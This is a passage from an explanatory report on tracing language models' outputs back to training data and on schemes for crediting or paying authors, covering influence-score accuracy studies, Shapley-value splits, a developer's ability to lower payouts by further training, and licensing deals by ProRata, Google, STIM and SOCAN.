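It is much less clear how accurate the scores would be. Heo and colleagues compared their scores with real retraining only on GPT-2, because retraining the larger models would have cost too much. For those models, they checked that the compressed scores agreed with EK-FAC, a slower approximation. Agreement with EK-FAC went along with better predictions on GPT-2, but this is indirect evidence about a model more than a hundred times larger. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting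 a language model's training data.

### Finding the documents that state a fact

An author who wants credit will care more about whether the method finds her work than about its average predictions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of small models. One model in each pair was trained on the full dataset, and the other on the same dataset without the sentences containing a particular fact. If only the first model could name Paris as the capital of France, it must have learned this from the removed sentences.

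They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. With models trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. In a closer look at one method's Wikipedia results, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because dividing by the length of the gradient favours very short texts.

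These sentences may have influenced the answer. A model that has seen the word "Paris" thousands of times is more likely to guess it when someone asks for a capital city. But whoever wrote "Buenos Aires, October 23." has no claim to credit for the model's knowledge of Argentina's capital. The method did better on some grammatical rules, for which up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained an example of the rule.

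The models in this test were small, and larger ones may show a smaller gap between the passages that most influence them and the passages that state the fact. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier research in which the most influential passages often didn't state the fact either, but the gap narrowed as models grew.

Repetition makes the search harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight Chinese model. One was that a made-up function always returns the same value. The facts appeared only in the researchers' documents, so the model must have learned them there.

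When one document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated the same fact in different words, fewer than 10% of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC were 70% and 45%. BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses for ranking, did well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way the methods calculate gradients. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole text drowns them out. The standard loss makes this worse:

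gradient of the standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. When p is 0.99, the standard loss gives a gradient one hundredth the size of the log-odds loss's, so the tokens the model has learned best count least. Switching to the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document produced a gain of 35 to 72 percentage points in the share of correct documents found, depending on the method.

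The new loss also helped on an existing set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model lowered accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% without it, so the method was finding documents that mattered much more to the model's accuracy. But even a perfect result on the invented facts would not identify an originator, because all 50 documents count as correct answers.

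A September paper on image generators, written mostly by researchers at Sony, warns against relying on such scores alone in a dispute. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) states that "attribution scores alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation" and advises combining them with independent evidence and the relevant context.

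The warning applies equally to text, because a document can strongly influence an answer even if the answer copies none of its sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the scores may identify the wrong documents, so a developer who used them to divide money among authors could pay those authors unfairly.

### What tracing can offer programmers

Programmers whose code a model repeats closely have the most to gain from text matching. A model developer that ran something like OLMoTrace on its training data could find the file that a generated function matches and show the user the author's notice and licence. Copilot's code referencing already does part of this, but it searches an index of public code instead of the model's training data.

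Renaming variables makes code harder to trace by simple matching, because each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with a method called HST on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind HST on a measure of how high each method ranked the true source.

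For a complete rewrite such as chardet's, influence scores might show that Claude had learned a good deal from Mark Pilgrim's library in training, but not that the rewrite contained any of his protected code.

### What tracing can offer researchers

Researchers whose ideas a model has used need a tracing method that doesn't depend on shared wording. Influence scores show some promise. Dai and colleagues studied sentences that don't contain a grammatical construction but may still help a model learn it. Removing the most influential of these sentences hurt the model's grammar more than removing the same number at random. This suggests the scores can find indirect sources a text search would miss, at least for grammar in small models.

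For a case like Stephen Miller's, a developer could trace the Mellin transform step and take the few hundred highest-scoring documents. A mathematician could then read them, follow their citations and look for the earliest one that contains the idea. But the list might well omit the right paper. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

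An ordinary literature search is cheaper than tracing, doesn't require access to the training data, and would have been enough to find Miller's paper. It is also all a company needs to follow the advisory group's rule on citing earlier work.

Tracing would be more useful to Andreas Thom and Tristan Buckmaster, who want to know whether OpenAI's models learned from their private sessions. No literature search can answer that. The speed of OLMoTrace suggests that OpenAI could search its training data for formulas from their drafts in seconds once it had built an index. If the drafts were in the data, influence scores could estimate whether they had affected the proofs.

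A high score would strengthen the mathematicians' case, particularly if the published papers on the same method scored much lower, but a low score wouldn't settle much, because these methods often miss documents that a model learned from.

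## Paying contributors by attribution score

Influence scores are too unreliable to determine who deserves credit for an idea, but several companies and researchers want to use them to divide money. An AI company would set aside part of its revenue, estimate how much each author's work contributed, and pay the authors in proportion. McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, calls this "nonsensical" from a copyright standpoint. That criticism is reasonable, because copyright doesn't cover influence. But he thinks such payments could become standard practice anyway, since neither record labels nor AI companies want to risk a final ruling on training.

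### The Shapley value

Dividing the money is difficult because different authors' work overlaps. Suppose a developer gives its model a quality score of 60 when it trains on A's data alone, 60 when it trains on B's alone, and 70 when it trains on both. Whoever comes first appears to contribute 60, and whoever comes second only 10. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to problems of this kind. His formula, the Shapley value, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join:

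A's share = (60 + 10) / 2 = 35

B's share is also 35, so the shares add up to 70. Under the Shapley value, the shares always add up to the whole result, contributors who add the same amount get equal shares, and data that never adds anything earns nothing.

These are sensible rules, but a contributor can exploit them by opening extra accounts. Suppose A registers a copy of her data under a second name. The model's quality stays at 70, because the copy contains nothing new. There are now three accounts, and B's is equally likely to come first, second or third:

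| Position of B | B adds | A's two accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 60 |
| Third | 10 | 60 |
| Average | 26.7 | 43.3 |

A gains 8.3 at B's expense. With nine accounts she would get 55, leaving B with 15.

A company can easily merge identical files, but it would struggle to catch a good paraphrase. The second account might also belong to an honest author who explained A's method in a textbook. A and the textbook author would then get 21.7 each, less than B, and the textbook would have reduced A's income by more than a third.

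Wührl and colleagues suggest ranking the oldest matching source first, so that nobody gains by making copies. A payment rule based on this would protect A if the company could establish the dates. But the textbook author might get nothing, even if the model learned more from her book than from A's paper.

Exact Shapley values also require far too much computation. The developer has to train a model on every combination of contributors' data, which means three models for two contributors and more than a million for 20. In 2024, Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed paying copyright owners by Shapley value, but Wührl and colleagues consider the retraining prohibitively expensive for large models. A developer could reduce the number of contributors by paying publishers instead of authors, or use gradients to estimate influence without retraining.

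### How a developer can lower authors' pay

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) argue in *FU-AUTHOR* that paying contributors by gradient-based scores is not incentive-compatible, meaning that people can defeat the purpose of the payments by pursuing their own interests within the rules. They show that a developer can reduce what it owes authors by training a model further on their books.

They imagine an independent attributor who decides what the developer owes. Some of the training data belongs to outside authors, and the rest is free, because it is out of copyright or the developer already has the rights. The attributor samples points in the model's output, scores every training example for its influence on each point, and gives equal payments to the k examples with the highest scores:

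authors' share = average of (authors' examples in the top k ÷ k)

If 700 of the top 1,000 examples come from the authors' books, the authors get 70 cents of each dollar. The developer doesn't have to pay out the other 30 cents, because the other 300 examples come from free data.

The assumptions favour the attributor, who has authentic copies of the data, examines the same model that customers use, and keeps the scoring method secret. The developer controls only the model's later training, but that is enough to shift the scores. A passage that a model has learned well tends to have a small gradient, and a small gradient tends to produce a low score. Fine-tuning on the authors' books therefore lowers those books' scores, while "unlearning" the free books (training the model to predict them less well) raises theirs.

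Keating and colleagues tested this on the 20 most downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, including *Moby-Dick*, *Frankenstein* and *Middlemarch*. All are out of copyright, but the team treated 15 as if their authors had to be paid and the other five as free. They repeated the test with five different divisions. They trained a small model with 11 million parameters on all the books and had it continue 200 excerpts, ten from each book. They then used GPT-4o to match each continuation to the book it sounded like.

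| Further training | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Next characters predicted correctly in authors' books | Continuations matched to the right book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning on authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning and mild unlearning of free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Fine-tuning and strong unlearning of free books | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% | 82.1% |

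LoGra and TRAK are both gradient-based scoring methods. With TRAK, the strongest version cut the authors' pay by 62.5%, and the worst-affected author lost almost 89%. In a separate test, the team trained a model on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. After further training aimed at one author, George Lucas's share for a passage about Luke and the Death Star fell from 45 cents to 10 cents, and most of the credit went to Shakespeare.

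The evidence that the developer keeps the value of the authors' work is weaker. The continuations sounded more like the right books, but the model became much worse at predicting the books' text, probably because it had memorised the passages it trained on. Keating and colleagues don't report how well the model predicted the free books after unlearning them. Unless royalties are a very large expense, a company is unlikely to damage its chatbot's knowledge of everything it owns or can use free.

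Fine-tuning alone is more worrying, even though it reduced pay by only 7% to 9%. Developers often fine-tune on the material they value most, so they could cut an author's pay by accident, and an outsider couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. The result needs repeating on larger models, which the team says it is doing.

In Keating and colleagues' experiments, a developer reduces what it owes by exploiting an approximate score. A's duplicate account is a different failure, because a contributor uses it to take money from other contributors. It works even when the Shapley values are exact, and it saves the developer nothing. Keating and colleagues don't prove a theorem about all payment schemes, and they say some may be sound but don't identify one.

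In this setup, the developer saves money only because it keeps whatever the attributor assigns to free data. If it had to pay outside authors a fixed percentage of its revenue regardless of the scores, it could still favour one author over another, but it couldn't reduce the total it paid them. Paying the same for every licensed work would remove the need for scores, but it would make duplication slightly more profitable than under the Shapley value. If A registered two works and B one, A would get 46.7 of the 70.

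### Negotiating the terms

Wührl and colleagues doubt that any single formula could suit everyone. A novelist may allow training only if she is paid, while an academic may let a search tool use her papers free as long as it cites them. Programmers may want credit for their algorithm even when a tool's output shares no text with their code. The Shapley value can't settle these differences, because using it assumes that everyone has already agreed to divide money according to influence.

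Their alternative, which they call a human-centric framework, involves five groups: creators, readers, publishers, platforms such as Reddit, and AI companies. They treat creators and readers as the primary parties and the others as intermediaries. For each use of AI, the relevant groups would go through three steps:

1. **Identify the parties and the use.** News search, for instance, involves different people from a fiction-writing tool.
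2. **Negotiate the outcome.** In news search, readers may want short, free answers, while publishers want quotations that prevent misrepresentation and a share of the revenue.
3. **Choose the method.** The parties decide what needs attribution, such as a claim or a plot, and in what order to list the sources. They also decide whether a work qualifies because the output resembles it, because it influenced the model, or simply because the developer used it.

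The last of these tests is the easiest to meet, since the developer only has to publish a list of what it used. The list may satisfy people who want acknowledgement but not payment.

Wührl and colleagues describe an imaginary writing assistant whose developer pays authors a fee when it trains on their books. If the assistant later suggests something close to a distinctive idea in one of the books, the user sees the author's name and the author receives a tiny payment, and then a larger one if the user keeps the idea. This would give authors both money and credit, but it depends on software that can reliably recognise similar plots and characters.

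The framework is more realistic than a universal formula about what people want, but it favours those who can organise. Wührl and colleagues' main example is a deal between the AI company ProRata and a body representing 99% of Danish news organisations, though they acknowledge that the deal may not reflect individual journalists' interests. Open-source programmers would find it much harder to bargain, because they are scattered across the world and no single body represents most of them.

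### ProRata and Google

The largest publishers can sell access directly for up to $50 million a year, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue-sharing schemes are also open to smaller publishers. ProRata's search engine, Gist, answers questions from licensed articles, and ProRata (2025) promises to credit and pay its partners whenever it uses their work. In *Newstex-ProRata content licensing partnership for fair AI attribution*, a ProRata executive told Ellis (2025) that the company shares half of Gist's revenue with partners, in proportion to how much of each answer comes from claims in their content.

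Suppose an answer earns two cents from advertising, half of which goes to its sources, and a newspaper supplies six of the answer's ten claims. If every claim counts equally, the newspaper gets 0.6 cents, or $6,000 for a million such answers. This method pays nothing for the use of work in training the model.

ProRata says it has licensed more than 500 publishers, including the Boston Globe and Vox. The 2,200 or more members of an American trade group can also join, according to MediaPost's *News/Media Alliance, ProRata AI Sign Content Licensing Deal*. The announcements give the percentage but not the sums paid. Half of Gist's revenue may be small, since Press Gazette reports that ProRata built Gist as a proof of concept and now focuses mostly on tools for publishers' own websites. In June 2026 BuzzFeed, Sports Illustrated and three other publishers adopted one of these tools, according to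 Ads of Brands' *5 Major Publishers Adopting Gist's New Ad Format* (2026).

Google has a pilot scheme that pays websites that contribute to its AI answers. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, relays a report by The Information that one early participant earns over $1 million a year. A later one has received $50,000 to $60,000 in total, and several small sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. For some of the small and midsize sites, the payments equal less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

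Google pays only when a page contributes "significantly" while the model is writing, and Google decides what counts as significant. Davies and Guaglione (2026) found in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that participants see a monthly sum but no explanation of how Google calculated it. A website owner whose payment falls therefore can't tell whether readers lost interest, the model changed or Google made a mistake. Google describes the scheme as an early test.

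### The Swedish music licence

Music is a natural place to try paying by influence, because collecting societies already track who wrote each song and distribute royalties. STIM, the Swedish society, launched an AI licence in September 2025. Its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs (Desmarais, 2025).

STIM shares payments for training equally among all the works in the licence. It shares payments for generated music according to how much each work influenced the output, using reports from an attribution company such as Sureel. If the reports aren't reliable enough, STIM will instead divide the payments for generated music according to how the AI service used the works in training. This fallback is wise because influence scores are still unreliable. STIM calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and initially asks for monthly reports to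 evaluate the technology.

STIM had 113,181 members in 2025, but far fewer may be in the AI licence, which began with a deliberately limited repertoire. Since June 2026, a song can enter a new AI licence only if its creator approves that song, according to STIM (2026). The headline figures in STIM's *Annual report 2025* include 2,658 million kronor paid to rights holders but don't separate out AI income, so you can't tell from them whether the licence has paid anyone a meaningful amount.

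The licence also depends on the attribution company being independent. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* describes Sureel as a neutral third party. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that in June 2026 Warner agreed to buy Sureel. Sureel is to keep operating as a separate platform, but Warner would profit from scores that favoured its own songs. STIM can approve other attribution companies, and it would be sensible to have one of them check Sureel's results.

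Canada's SOCAN, which has more than 200,000 members, has made a similar agreement with the company Musical AI. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) says that artists who opt in should receive credit and payment when their work measurably influences a song. The title of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) indicates that payment will come later than tracking. According to Global News, Musical AI advertises "precise percentage breakdowns" of influence, though these percentages could still be inaccurate.

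### A cheque without a name

STIM's scheme can pay a songwriter without telling listeners who she is. STIM's *License for AI services* requires AI companies to report the works that influenced each song and to label the song as AI-generated, but its listed commitments don't include naming the songwriters publicly. An established songwriter who lives on royalties may be satisfied with this, though a newcomer also needs people to discover her.

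Wührl and colleagues also argue that a blanket licence can meet some financial needs without detailed attribution, but can't build anyone's reputation. Even for a publisher, money replaces only part of the value of a visit. The Media Copilot's *What publishers should get from AI besides money* (2026) points out that publishers also used visits to learn what their audiences wanted.

Payments also become very small when there are many contributors. If AI companies paid $60 million a year for Stack Overflow's roughly 60 million questions and answers, an equal split would be about $1 per post. Someone who had written 200 answers would get about $200 a year, which is worth much less than a job offer from an employer who had noticed their answers.

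She might not even get that. The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly the RSL Collective, negotiates with AI companies on behalf of publishers, and RSL Collective's *written evidence (AIC0023)* lists Stack Overflow among its supporters. The collective told WAN-IFRA (2026) that it passes revenue "to the publishers who created the content". But volunteers created the content on Stack Overflow, and they would receive neither payment nor credit unless the company chose to share the money.

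### A name without a cheque

Credit without payment is enough for many researchers and some open-source programmers, whose reputations help them get jobs. Stephen Miller asked OpenAI for a citation, not a royalty. But recognition didn't protect Tailwind's revenue, and freelance illustrators need income to pay rent, even if photographers will give up some money for credit.

Crediting people by name has two practical advantages over paying them. First, adding a name doesn't reduce anyone else's credit, at least until the list is too long for anyone to read. A paper can cite both A and a textbook author in full, but a fixed pool pays A less when the textbook author joins it. Second, outsiders can check credit. Miller could spot a missing citation in a public manuscript, whereas participants in Google's pilot can't find out how Google calculated their payments.

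Companies can also separate credit from payment, as Google does in its scheme. Rijo reports that, according to Google's documentation, a site earns nothing from a link that Google adds after the model has written the answer, even though readers see the site's name.

### Pooled funds

Communities that share their work freely could receive money through a common fund, with no need to score individuals. AI companies would contribute a percentage of their revenue, and an independent board would award grants for work the community needs, such as maintaining a library, writing documentation or checking AI-generated proofs.

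Both parts of this have precedents. France charges a levy on devices that people use to copy music and films, and the law reserves a quarter of the proceeds for cultural projects instead of individual royalties. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022, uses public money to maintain open-source software that many other programs rely on. The advisory group on AI-generated proofs wants AI companies to fund something similar in mathematics.

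The closest new scheme in AI is the Internet Licensing Collective's pool. Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026, paying a blanket fee linked to revenue for content in its AI search engine, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). The collective would not disclose the amount. It pays publishers according to how Yahoo uses their content, so it still has to measure each publisher's contribution, though not each author's.

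A grant fund avoids both failures described earlier. Contributors gain nothing by opening a second account if the board pays for future work, and a developer can't lower its bill by changing the scores if the bill depends only on revenue. The fund could also support useful work that earns little recognition, which would partly correct the way credit can steer researchers towards the wrong problems. It could start immediately, without waiting for tracing to improve.

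It would have the usual faults of grant-making. Boards may favour famous applicants, and the people who write good proposals do not always do the most important work. If contributions were voluntary, each AI company would have a reason to let its competitors pay, since open-source software and published research are available to all of them. A levy would solve that problem but would need legislation.

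Grants also pay for work that still needs doing. Mark Pilgrim, who started the chardet library, stopped working on it long ago, so a fund for its upkeep would have no reason to pay him. Any recognition for starting it would have to come from an acknowledgement.
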